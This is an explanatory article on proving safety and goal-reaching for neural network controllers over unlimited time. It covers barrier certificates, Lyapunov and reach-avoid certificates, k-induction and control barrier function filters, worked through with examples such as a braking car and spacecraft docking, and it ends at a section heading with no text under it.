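# Lyapunov and barrier certificates for verifying neural network controllers over unlimited time

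## What does it mean to verify a learned controller for all time, and why is it hard?

Engineers use Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates to prove that a controlled system will behave correctly for as long as it runs. Each is a function that assigns a number to every state the system can be in. The value of a Lyapunov function falls as the system moves, until the system reaches its target. A barrier certificate separates the states where the system may start from the states it must never enter, with a boundary that no motion of the system crosses. Both tools are older than machine learning, but they have drawn new interest because neural networks can now control spacecraft, aircraft, robots and drug pumps, and nobody can tell from a trained network's weights what it will do in every situation. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a system meets its specification in every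 case the specification covers.

### The closed loop and its runs

A controller acts again and again. At each time step it receives the current state x of the system and outputs an action π(x), where π is the policy, here a neural network. The system then moves to a new state

x' = f(x, π(x)),

where f stands for the dynamics: the laws of motion of the spacecraft, say, or the rate at which a body clears a drug. The controller and the system together form a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the controller sees next. A run is the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … that results from applying this rule over and over, starting from some initial state x₀.

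For example, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied spacecraft docking in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, using a benchmark they developed with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force. A small craft has to approach another one in two dimensions. The state consists of four numbers, two for the position relative to the target craft and two for the velocity. The network outputs two thrust forces, and f follows from the equations of orbital motion. Three sets of states define the task. The initial set holds the positions and velocities from which the craft may start. The goal set is a square 0.7 metres wide around the target. The unsafe set contains every state in which the craft exceeds a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the target and rises by about 0.002 metres per second for each metre of separation.

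The craft must never enter the unsafe set, which is a safety property, and it must eventually enter the goal set, which is a liveness property. A task with both requirements is called a reach-avoid task. If a run violates the safety property, the finite part of the run up to the violation is enough to prove it. A run violates the liveness property only if it continues forever without reaching the goal, so no finite number of steps can prove a violation. For example, a craft that has not docked after a thousand steps may still dock on the next one.

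A "for all time" claim therefore covers every initial state in a continuum and every step of runs that never end.

### Why tests do not settle the matter

Simulation can test only finitely many starting states, each for a finite time. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much it can miss. The prototype replaced a very large lookup table of turn advisories with 45 small neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined it under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions or near-collisions on average. With the aircraft at different altitudes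 and closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had none.

The system was still unsafe. Bak and Tran computed backwards from collision states and usually found a failure in under a minute. Further search found failures under conditions that random sampling had not reached. In one, the protected aircraft flew at 964 feet per second, whereas its highest speed in any failure from the 150 million simulations with vertical closure was 343 feet per second.

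Testing is even weaker evidence for liveness. A simulated run that reaches the goal proves liveness only for its own initial state, and a run that has not yet reached the goal proves nothing either way unless it returns to exactly the same state as before and so must repeat itself. Mandal and colleagues show a run of their first docking controller that starts less than a metre from the target, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps. A test that stopped too early would have wrongly recorded this run as a failure. In related experiments on the same task, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports 4,000 random trials for each of several network designs, with a cut-off at 2,000 steps. Even small networks learned to dock fairly reliably, but safety was harder to achieve, and larger networks did not make it robust.

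Falsification is a more deliberate kind of testing that uses optimisation to search for a run that violates the specification. It scales well and finds real faults, but as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, failing to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists.

### Why a proof about the network alone is not enough

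A neural network verifier can prove that every input in a given region leads to an acceptable output. For example, researchers have often checked whether the ACAS Xu networks command a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property concerns a single evaluation of the network. It doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn, or what the network will command a second later, when the geometry has changed. Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories steered it back in.

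In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the two kinds of question step-wise and multi-step. A policy can pass a local robustness check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound and because the policy determines which states it will reach. Most available tools address the easier, step-wise question. Among the non-probabilistic methods the survey compares, all but one are step-wise, and the exception is based on Lyapunov functions.

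There are two direct ways to put the dynamics back in and follow the closed loop forward in time, but both work less well as the number of steps grows.

### Unrolling the loop

The first approach is to write the whole run as one formula. Since x₁ = f(x₀, π(x₀)) and x₂ = f(x₁, π(x₁)), a run of T steps needs T copies each of the network and the dynamics. A solver can then search for an initial state x₀ that makes any of x₁, …, x_T unsafe. Computer scientists call this bounded model checking. If the solver proves that no such x₀ exists, the system is safe for T steps.

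Mandal and colleagues began with a docking network that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Docking takes 50 steps or more on average, and 50 copies of the network, one for each step, contain 25,600 hidden neurons. The most common neuron in verification work, the ReLU, either passes its input on or outputs zero, and an exact solver may have to consider both cases for each neuron in each copy. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and so with the length of the run. Mandal and colleagues cut the layers to 20 neurons each, partly to keep verification times reasonable.

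Better algorithms can make checking a fixed number of steps much faster. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compute bounds through the whole unrolled loop on graphics processors and split the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose. On a simple model of a steered vehicle over 50 steps, their tool took 79 seconds, while an older solver that encodes the loop as an integer program took four and a half hours. But the resulting theorem still covers only 50 steps, so a collision at step 51 would not contradict it. A variant called k-induction avoids this limit by starting from an arbitrary state instead of following runs from an initial one.

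### Propagating sets of states

The second way follows sets of states instead of single runs. Let R₀ be the initial set, and let R₁ be the set of all states f(x, π(x)) with x in R₀. R₂ follows from R₁ in the same way, and so on. If none of the reachable sets R₀, …, Rₖ overlaps the unsafe set, no run enters the unsafe set in its first k steps. If Rₖ lies inside the goal set, every run has reached the goal by step k.

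Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that exact reachable sets are in general intractable for nonlinear dynamics and neural networks. Tools therefore compute a simpler set, often a box, that is certain to contain the true one. If the box doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true set, so the proof stays valid. Verification is still difficult because the next step starts from the whole box, including the parts that no run can reach.

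Enclosing reachable sets in boxes can introduce an error that grows quickly. Suppose the dynamics only rotate the state by 45 degrees at each step, and the initial set is a square with sides of length 1. The true reachable set is always a square of that size. But the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides of length √2, the box around that box after the next rotation has sides of length 2, and after ten steps the computed set is 32 times too wide in each direction. This is called the wrapping effect. Set shapes that can tilt with the motion reduce it but require more computation. Akinwande and colleagues, who report their reachable sets as boxes, suspect that the wrapping effect is why a rival tool with more flexible shapes beat theirs on the three benchmarks with turning vehicles.

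Their comparison is a good measure of the state of the art in late 2026. It uses 12 problems from an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The specification holds in eight of the problems, and their tool proved it in six. In the other four problems, it still computed the reachable sets. No other tool in the comparison handled as many problems. None of the six tools could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with only four. A controller may still be safe when a tool fails to prove it, because the overlap between the computed reachable set and the unsafe set may lie entirely in the surplus that the approximation added.

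Mandal and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own docking problem. Working forwards, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. Working backwards from the goal, they found it hard to compute large enough sets of earlier states. They also divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from each cell to every cell reachable from it, hoping to show that the arrows never form a loop. Loops kept appearing, and they grew longer as the cells became smaller.

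Another option is to restrict the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026) studies controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells. The verifier then doesn't have to bound a network over continuous regions, which makes reachability analysis much more scalable, but the analysis still runs only up to a chosen horizon T. More generally, Marzari and colleagues observe that the surplus grows with the horizon, and Manganaris and colleagues find that set propagation has succeeded mostly on small simulated systems.

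A finite reachability computation can sometimes cover all time. If a computed reachable set falls inside an earlier one, no new states can appear afterwards. A backward search can also cover all time if it runs out of predecessors. Bak and Tran obtained a proof of this sort for a version of ACAS Xu that rounds its inputs, provided that the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. But accumulated error makes the computed sets grow, which makes such proofs harder to obtain.

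Some applications have no reasonable time horizon. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its blood concentration is too high. The network prescribes a dose every 12 hours, and a proof for the first 50 doses would not cover the fifty-first. Sirman and colleagues judged that closed-loop tools could not provide guarantees without a time limit, because the tools' errors compound. They instead proved that if the concentration is within the safe limit now, the next dose the network proposes will not push it above the limit. Induction extends this result to every later dose.

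### An idea with two origins

The idea of drawing a conclusion about all time from a condition on a single moment is much older than neural networks. In his 1892 doctoral thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov studied when a system that starts near an equilibrium stays near it. Nobody can solve the equations of motion for most nonlinear systems, so Lyapunov looked for a function resembling energy, lowest at the equilibrium, and checked whether the equations make it rise or fall at each state. If it never rises, the equilibrium is stable, so stability can be proved without solving the equations.

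Computer scientists faced a similar obstacle in programs with loops, which may repeat any number of times. In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed attaching statements about the variables to points in a program and proving that each instruction keeps them true. These statements, called invariants, show that the program never does something wrong. To show that the program finishes, Floyd used a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease for ever, now known as a ranking function. Control theory had separately arrived at the same idea, with Lyapunov's falling energy as the counterpart of the ranking function and a region that a physical system cannot leave as the counterpart of the invariant.

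The two lines came together in the study of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for these systems. A barrier certificate is a function that is at most zero on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, with a condition on the dynamics that prevents any run from crossing from the initial states to the unsafe ones. Aaron Ames and colleagues later developed control barrier functions, which can be used to choose actions as well as to check them. These functions are non-negative on the safe states, and in each safe state at least one available action keeps them non-negative.

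Unrolling a learned controller for fifty steps requires fifty copies of the network. A condition on a single step requires only one copy, however long the system will run, and no error passes from one step to the next. However, the condition has to hold at every relevant state, including states that no test has visited, and someone has to find a function that satisfies it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends first on whether checking one step can replace checking all steps.

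## How can checking one step prove something about every step?

Mathematical induction lets us check one step instead of all of them. If a property holds at the start of every run, and no step leads from a state with the property to a state without it, then the property holds forever. A barrier certificate expresses such a property as an inequality.

### The barrier conditions

A function B on the states is a barrier certificate for the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)) if it meets three conditions:

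- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- for every state x, if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

*Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) gives the same conditions for a system whose actions have yet to be chosen, whereas here the policy π has already fixed the action.

To prove safety, let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run. Since x₀ is an initial state, B(x₀) ≤ 0. Whenever B(xₜ) ≤ 0, the step condition gives B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0. By induction, B(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t. But B is positive on every unsafe state, so no xₜ is unsafe.

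The set {B ≤ 0} is an inductive invariant, meaning that it contains every initial state and no single step leads out of it. The step condition must hold at every state in the set, because the proof does not involve computing which of them are reachable. If the condition fails at an unreachable state in the set, the system may still be safe, but this B does not prove it.

### A car braking towards a wall

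Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and moves at a whole-number speed v. In each time step it covers a distance v, and then its brakes reduce the speed by one until it stops:

d' = d − v,  v' = max(v − 1, 0).

The unsafe states are those with d < 0, where the car has gone through the wall. From d = 10 and v = 3, the car moves to d = 7, then to 5, then to 4, where it stops without hitting the wall.

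The safety property itself, d ≥ 0, is true at every step of the run, but it is not inductive, meaning that its truth at one step does not guarantee its truth at the next. It corresponds to B = −d, which meets the conditions on initial and unsafe states but fails the step condition. For example, the state d = 1, v = 3 satisfies d ≥ 0, but one step later d = −2. The car never reaches that state on its way from d = 10, but the step condition still applies to it.

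The property leaves out the speed. A car with speed v will still travel v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 before it stops, so it needs at least that much room. This suggests the stronger property d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, or

B(d, v) = v(v + 1)/2 − d.

At the initial state, B = 6 − 10 = −4. At any unsafe state d is negative and v(v + 1)/2 is not, so B > 0. For the step condition, suppose that d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. If v ≥ 1, then v' = v − 1, and

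d' = d − v ≥ v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2 = v'(v' + 1)/2.

If v = 0, the car stands still, so the property still holds. The property is therefore inductive, and the car is safe for all time. The same argument proves safety from every other starting state with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, however high the speed.

### Finding the stronger property

The algebra was easy once we had the formula v(v + 1)/2. Most of the work in a proof of this kind is finding the stronger property. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that discovering useful invariants is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it in every case, and very difficult in practice.

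*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. To see why a safe system must have one, let B be 0 on every state that some run reaches and 1 on all other states. A step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, and no unsafe state is reachable in a safe system, so B meets all the conditions. The difficulty is that writing down this B would require the exact reachable set, which nobody could compute in the first place. A useful certificate has to be much simpler than the reachable set and still exclude the unsafe states.

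Engineers choose a family of functions, such as polynomials of a fixed degree or neural networks of a fixed size, and search within it, so a failed search may mean only that the family was too small. Suppose a search for the braking car allowed only a linear condition on d and v, together with the bound v ≤ 3. The condition d ≥ 3v works, because d − v ≥ 2v, and 2v ≥ 3(v − 1) whenever v ≤ 3. It covers the start at d = 10, v = 3. But no linear condition covers a start at d = 8, v = 3, although the car would stop two metres short of the wall.

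Knowledge about the dynamics can narrow the search. A system is monotone if raising any component of its state never lowers any component of the next state. The braking car is monotone if its position is measured as distance forward instead of distance from the wall, because starting further forward or faster never leaves it further back or slower one step later. Alavi and colleagues prove that every safe monotone system has a monotone barrier certificate, provided that raising a component of an unsafe state never makes the state safe. The car's B is an example, since it rises with speed and with nearness to the wall. By searching for certificates only among monotone neural networks, they certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables.

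### Looking back over several steps

Another option is to keep the original property and assume more about the past. This method is called k-induction, and people verifying hardware and software used it before control theorists did. It requires showing that the property holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it holds in any k consecutive states, it also holds in the next. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1.

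The plain property d ≥ 0 can be proved this way. The proof still fails with k = 2, because a car at d = 3, v = 3 moves to d = 0, v = 2, and then to d = −2. It also fails with k = 3, because a car at d = 5, v = 3 passes through d = 2 and d = 0 before it reaches d = −1. With k = 4 the proof works if v ≤ 3, a bound that holds in every run from the given start because the speed never rises. The car has stopped by the fourth state, so the fifth state is the same as the fourth. The first four states of the actual run are also safe, which completes the proof without a formula for the stopping distance.

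However, the required k grows with the car's top speed. A car that can start at speed 30 needs k = 31, and if there is no speed limit, no value of k is large enough. For a neural controller, a larger k also means unrolling the loop over more steps, which again adds computation.

Amir and colleagues tried k-induction on Aurora, a network with 48 hidden neurons that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. They wanted to show that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if conditions on the line stay excellent. An infinite run in which it never does would contain k consecutive states without an increase, for any k, so ruling out such a sequence for one k proves the property. They did this with k = 2 in a few seconds. To show that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, they needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours.

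When k is too small, the solver returns a counterexample that is inconclusive because it may start from an unreachable state, like the car at d = 5, v = 3. Amir and colleagues' tool therefore alternates k-induction with bounded model checking from the initial states, and raises k until one of them gives a definite answer or time runs out.

The two approaches can also be combined. Alavi and colleagues make the number of steps a parameter of the barrier certificate, so a certificate that fails for one step may succeed for several. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) also replaces the single function with a set of functions, which allows a wider choice of shapes.

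### Proving that a run must arrive

An invariant can show that a car never hits a wall, but not that it ever reaches its destination, because a car that never moves also avoids every wall. Proving liveness, meaning that something eventually happens, needs a different argument, based on a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

Suppose a function V never falls below some number m, and at every state outside the goal, one step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε > 0. If the first n states of a run, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, are all outside the goal, then

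m ≤ V(xₙ) ≤ V(x₀) − nε,

and so n ≤ (V(x₀) − m)/ε. The run cannot stay outside the goal for longer than that. V is a ranking function in Floyd's sense.

For the braking car, let the goal be to stop and let V be the speed v. The speed is never negative and drops by one each step until the car stops, so m = 0 and ε = 1. From v = 3, the car stops within three steps.

The argument needs a fixed ε. If the brakes instead halved the speed at each step, the speed would fall from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 and keep falling, but never reach zero. Classical Lyapunov theory often proves this kind of convergence, in which a system gets arbitrarily close to its target but may never reach it. Enlarging the goal from a point to a region fixes this. If any speed of at most 0.1 counts as stopped, each step that starts outside the goal lowers the speed by more than 0.05, so the argument works again with ε = 0.05.

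But a falling speed doesn't keep the car from hitting the wall. If the car starts at d = 1, v = 3, its speed falls and it still crashes. A reach-avoid task needs both kinds of proof, although a single function can supply them. The two are also connected. V has to fall only at states that runs visit, but Murali and colleagues explain that this reachable set is usually unknown, so one checks the decrease over an inductive invariant that contains it.

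Mandal and colleagues applied the decrease argument to spacecraft docking. Their craft sometimes moves away from the target before it turns back, so the distance to the target, the natural choice for V, does not fall at every step. They therefore used k-induction to prove a weaker property, that within some number of steps either the distance or the speed falls by at least ε. Both are sums of absolute values along the two axes. They checked positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis, and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second along each. They split this box into 71 regions, and the proof succeeded in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

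The craft must therefore eventually move towards the target, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling by ε, and speed cannot become negative. But the craft could still approach a little, retreat while it slows down, and approach again without ever docking, because neither its distance from the target nor its speed has to fall at every step. The missing property is that a craft moving towards the target gets closer by a fixed amount within k steps. Mandal and colleagues identified this property but left its proof to later work. The conclusion also depends on the craft staying inside the box they checked, which is a separate invariance claim.

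### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and engineers often describe them by a rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), instead of a next state. The derivative of B along the dynamics then takes the place of the step:

dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)).

Here the gradient ∇B lists how steeply B rises in each direction of the state space. If dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state, then B never rises along a run, so a run that starts with B ≤ 0 keeps B ≤ 0 forever.

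In a continuous version of the braking car, d changes at the rate −v, and v changes at the rate −1 until the car stops. The stopping distance is v²/2, so B = v²/2 − d, and dB/dt = v·(−1) + v = 0. At speed 3 the car needs 4.5 metres to stop instead of 6, because it slows down throughout each second and not just at the end.

A continuous run can leave the set {B ≤ 0} only through its boundary, where B = 0, so it is enough to check the derivative there. Mitio Nagumo published this result in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. By one of his theorems, no run leaves the set if dB/dt < 0 at every boundary point. If a run left, B would be zero at that moment and positive immediately afterwards, so it could not be falling. The theorem also allows functions with kinks, as long as their steepness is limited.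 This is convenient for functions built from ReLU neurons, which have many kinks.

If the condition on the boundary is weakened to dB/dt ≤ 0, the gradient of B must not vanish there, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) stress in *Control Barrier Functions*. For example, let dx/dt = 1 and B = x³. At x = 0, dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, but x still moves from negative to positive values, and so does B.

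This shortcut doesn't work for discrete-time systems, because a step can jump over the boundary. The car, for example, went from d = 1 to d = −2 without being at d = 0. The step condition therefore has to hold on the whole set {B ≤ 0}.

### A safe policy and a safe action

All the certificates so far concern one fixed policy. A very similar formula makes a different claim:

- *The policy is safe:* for every x with B(x) ≤ 0, B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.
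- *A safe action exists:* for every x with B(x) ≤ 0, there is an allowed action u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0.

Control engineers call the set {B ≤ 0} forward invariant if a given controller keeps the system inside it, and control invariant if some controller could. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms for work on fighter jets.

Suppose the driver can now choose at each step whether to brake. Wherever d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, braking preserves that inequality, so a safe action always exists. But a driver who stays at v = 3 and never brakes goes from d = 10 to 7, 4, 1 and then −2, hitting the wall. The function B still proves that the car can avoid the wall, but not that this driver will. Similarly, finding a control barrier function for a vehicle does not verify the neural network that drives it.

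Sometimes u is a disturbance, such as wind, rather than a choice. Then the inequality has to hold for every possible u, a requirement Alavi and colleagues call robust safety.

### Control Lyapunov and control barrier functions

A proof that good actions exist is useful because it also shows which actions are good. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed this idea for stability in the 1980s and 1990s. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at every state some allowed action achieves

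dV/dt ≤ −γ(V),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For a point that moves at the rate dx/dt = u, with its target at x = 0, one can take V = x². Then dV/dt = 2xu, and the action u = −x gives dV/dt = −2V. Any controller that always picks an action of this kind, and doesn't change its actions too abruptly from one state to the next, drives the system to the target.

A Lyapunov function V can also provide safety, since V never rises. But Ames and colleagues point out that this condition is too restrictive, because it also makes every smaller set {V ≤ c} invariant. The system can then never move to a state with higher V, even when it is far from any unsafe state.

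A control barrier function h removes this restriction. It is non-negative on the safe set, so its sign is opposite to that of B, and at every state some allowed action achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is again increasing with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, as in Nagumo's result. Further inside, h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero. With α(h) = h, the proof is short. The quantity eᵗh has the derivative eᵗ(dh/dt + h), which is never negative, so h(t) ≥ e⁻ᵗh(0). If h starts positive, it stays positive.

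Under mild conditions on the safe set, if some controller can keep the system inside it, then h meets the relaxed condition for some α. The condition also helps the system recover if noise pushes it out of the safe set. There, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h must rise.

### Correcting a policy's action

These functions make it possible to place a filter between a policy and the system. At each moment the filter looks for the action closest to the one the policy requested, among those that satisfy the barrier condition:

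minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

For many mechanical systems, the rate of change depends linearly on the action u, in the form dx/dt = p(x) + q(x)u. The constraint is then linear in u and the objective is quadratic, and computers can solve such quadratic programs very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) reports that related controllers had run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

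As an example, take a point moving with dx/dt = u towards a wall at x = 10, and let h = 10 − x and α(h) = h. Since dh/dt = −u, the barrier condition is u ≤ 10 − x. At x = 4 the speed limit is 6, so a requested speed of 5 passes unchanged. At x = 8 the limit is 2, so the filter cuts the request to 2. If the policy keeps requesting 5, the point slows as it nears the wall and never reaches it. A steeper α makes the filter intervene later. With α(h) = 3h, the limit at x = 8 would be 6, and the request would pass. The older condition dh/dt ≥ 0 would forbid any movement towards the wall, even from far away.

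The filter evaluates π(x) but doesn't depend on how the network computes it, so nobody has to analyse the network. Someone must still prove that h is a valid control barrier function at every relevant state. The resulting guarantee applies to the policy only when it runs with the filter.

A filter of this kind also doesn't guarantee progress. If the goal lies beyond the wall, the point stays in front of the wall forever. In an adaptive cruise control problem, Ames and colleagues handled the conflict between safety and progress by adding a control Lyapunov condition for the desired speed. The program may violate this condition at a penalty, but it must satisfy the barrier condition for the following distance. In their simulation, a car with a desired speed of 22 metres per second slows to match a slower car in front, and returns to its desired speed when it safely can. *Filtering for Liveness*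 (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for a different requirement, that the system may leave a set but must return to it in time.

### When the brakes are too weak

A quadratic program can have no solution. In the braking car, this happens with the naive choice h = d at d = 1, v = 3. Braking changes the speed at once but the distance only one step later, so no action can keep the distance from becoming −2 at the next step.

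A slightly better attempt is h = d − v, which leaves enough room for the next step but fails because the brakes can reduce the speed by only one per step. At d = 3, v = 3, where h = 0, the next distance is 0 and the next speed is at least 2, so the next value of h is at most −2 and the filter has no admissible action. This h would work if the brakes could stop the car in one step, because any state with d ≥ v would then lead to d' = d − v ≥ 0 and v' = 0. The function h = d − v(v + 1)/2 accounts for the limit of the brakes, and full braking is admissible at every state where this h is non-negative.

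Ames and colleagues met the same problem in cruise control. They started with the common rule that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. The corresponding h is valid if the wheels can apply unlimited force, but in simulation the filter exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They replaced it with functions based on the distance a car needs when its braking is limited. One of these gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored, and another has a simpler formula but a smaller safe set.

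Van Wijk and colleagues observe that when actuators are limited, the set of states that satisfy a safety requirement is unlikely to be control invariant, so engineers usually have to look for a smaller set inside it. One way is to choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre from state x. Ames and colleagues show that this gives a valid control barrier function under mild conditions. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is d, so the smallest future margin is d − v(v + 1)/2, the same formula as before. For more complicated systems, a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre. The quadratic program also requires the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many components.

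Singletary and colleagues built a filter for a modified F-16 that avoids the gradient. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe set. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. These flights are test evidence from one aircraft with a human pilot. The guarantee for all time comes from a theorem, which assumes that the backup manoeuvre ends in a small set that the aircraft can stay in forever. This assumption has to be established separately. A common choice for the small set is a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function, {V ≤ β}, which no run can leave because V never rises.

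## How does one function prove that a controller reaches its goal and avoids danger?

A sublevel set {V ≤ β} of a Lyapunov function V confines any run that starts inside it. If V keeps falling and is bounded below, the run also cannot stay in the set forever without reaching the goal. V can therefore prove both halves of a reach-avoid task if the set contains every initial state and no unsafe state.

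### The conditions and the proof

Let V be a function on the states that never falls below some number m. V is a reach-avoid certificate for the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)) if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x;
- V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* applies these conditions to spacecraft docking. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) includes the lower bound in the definition. When V is a neural network, the bound holds automatically because a computer's number format has a lowest value.

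To see why the conditions are enough, take any run from an initial state and suppose that its first n states, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, lie outside the goal. Since V(x₀) ≤ β, the third condition applies at x₀ and gives V(x₁) ≤ β − ε. This is still below β, so the condition applies at x₁ as well and gives V(x₂) ≤ β − 2ε. Continuing in this way,

V(xₜ) ≤ β − tε for every t from 0 to n.

None of these states is unsafe, because V is at most β on all of them and at least α on unsafe states. The run must also arrive, by the same argument as for a ranking function. V cannot fall below m, so the number of steps before the run first enters the goal is at most

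(β − m)/ε.

Unlike an ordinary ranking function, V needs no separate invariant, because the decrease required on {V ≤ β} also keeps the run inside that set.

The states with V between β and α form a buffer. No run from an initial state enters it on the way to the goal, so V may rise or fall there. The proof requires α to be greater than β, but the gap can be any size. The docking experiments used β = 1 and α = 1.00001.

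### A system that halves its state

Suppose the closed loop is x' = x/2, where x is a single number. The initial states are those with |x| ≤ 4, the goal is |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 8. Let V = |x|.

The largest value of V on an initial state is 4 and the smallest on an unsafe state is 8, so β = 4 and α = 8 work. A step from x lowers V by |x|/2, which is more than 0.5 at every state outside the goal, so ε = 0.5 works. V is never negative, so m = 0, and every run reaches the goal within (4 − 0)/0.5 = 8 steps.

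The true worst case is 2 steps, from 4 to 2 to 1. The bound is too high partly because it assumes that every step lowers V by only 0.5, the smallest possible drop, although the step from 4 to 2 lowers V by 2. It also counts steps until V reaches 0, although the goal begins at 1.

For learned certificates, the bound can be far looser, so that it proves the craft will arrive but is no use for estimating when. The docking experiments used ε = 10⁻⁷ and gave goal states the value −10. If V never falls below −10, the bound is 11/10⁻⁷, or 110 million steps. Simulated controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

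### After the run arrives

The third condition applies only outside the goal, so nothing restricts the step a run takes from a goal state. Suppose the system still halves its state when |x| > 1, but multiplies it by 20 when |x| ≤ 1. V = |x| meets all three conditions with the same α, β and ε as before. But the run from x = 4 goes to 2, then 1, then 20, which is far inside the unsafe set.

The docking work formally defines the task as avoiding unsafe states at all times, but its proof covers only the states up to the first arrival at the goal. Wang and colleagues define the task as avoiding unsafe states until arrival, which is what the conditions prove. The difference matters for a drug pump or a warehouse robot, which keeps working after it reaches a target, but hardly matters for a craft whose mission ends when it docks.

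One more condition guarantees safety for all time: if x is a goal state and V(x) ≤ β, then V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ β. The set {V ≤ β} is then a full inductive invariant, so a run that reaches the goal stays safe afterwards, though it may leave the goal.

If the system must also stay at the goal, the task is called reach-avoid-stay. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines it as requiring a time T after which every run from the initial set is in the goal, while no run is ever unsafe. Asymptotic stability instead requires runs that start near the target to stay near it and converge to it, but they may never reach it, just as the car whose brakes halve its speed never quite stops.

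Three versions of the example, which differ only inside the goal, separate these properties:

| Step from a state with \|x\| ≤ 1 | Reach-avoid | Reach-avoid-stay | Asymptotically stable at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' = x/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x' = −x | yes | yes | no |
| x' = 20x | yes | no | no |

In the second version, a run that reaches 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so it stays in the goal without converging. V = |x| is a valid reach-avoid certificate for all three versions.

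Requiring a system to stay safe even after it reaches its target can make a proof impossible, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. For systems with random disturbances, one kind of certificate they compare bounds the probability that a run stays safe at all times. If the safe region is bounded and the disturbances are Gaussian, almost every run eventually leaves the region, so this certificate proves nothing, even if the run has a good chance of reaching the target first. Cao and colleagues consider the certificate suitable when the system can remain in the target or when the run ends there.

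### Does every correct controller have a certificate?

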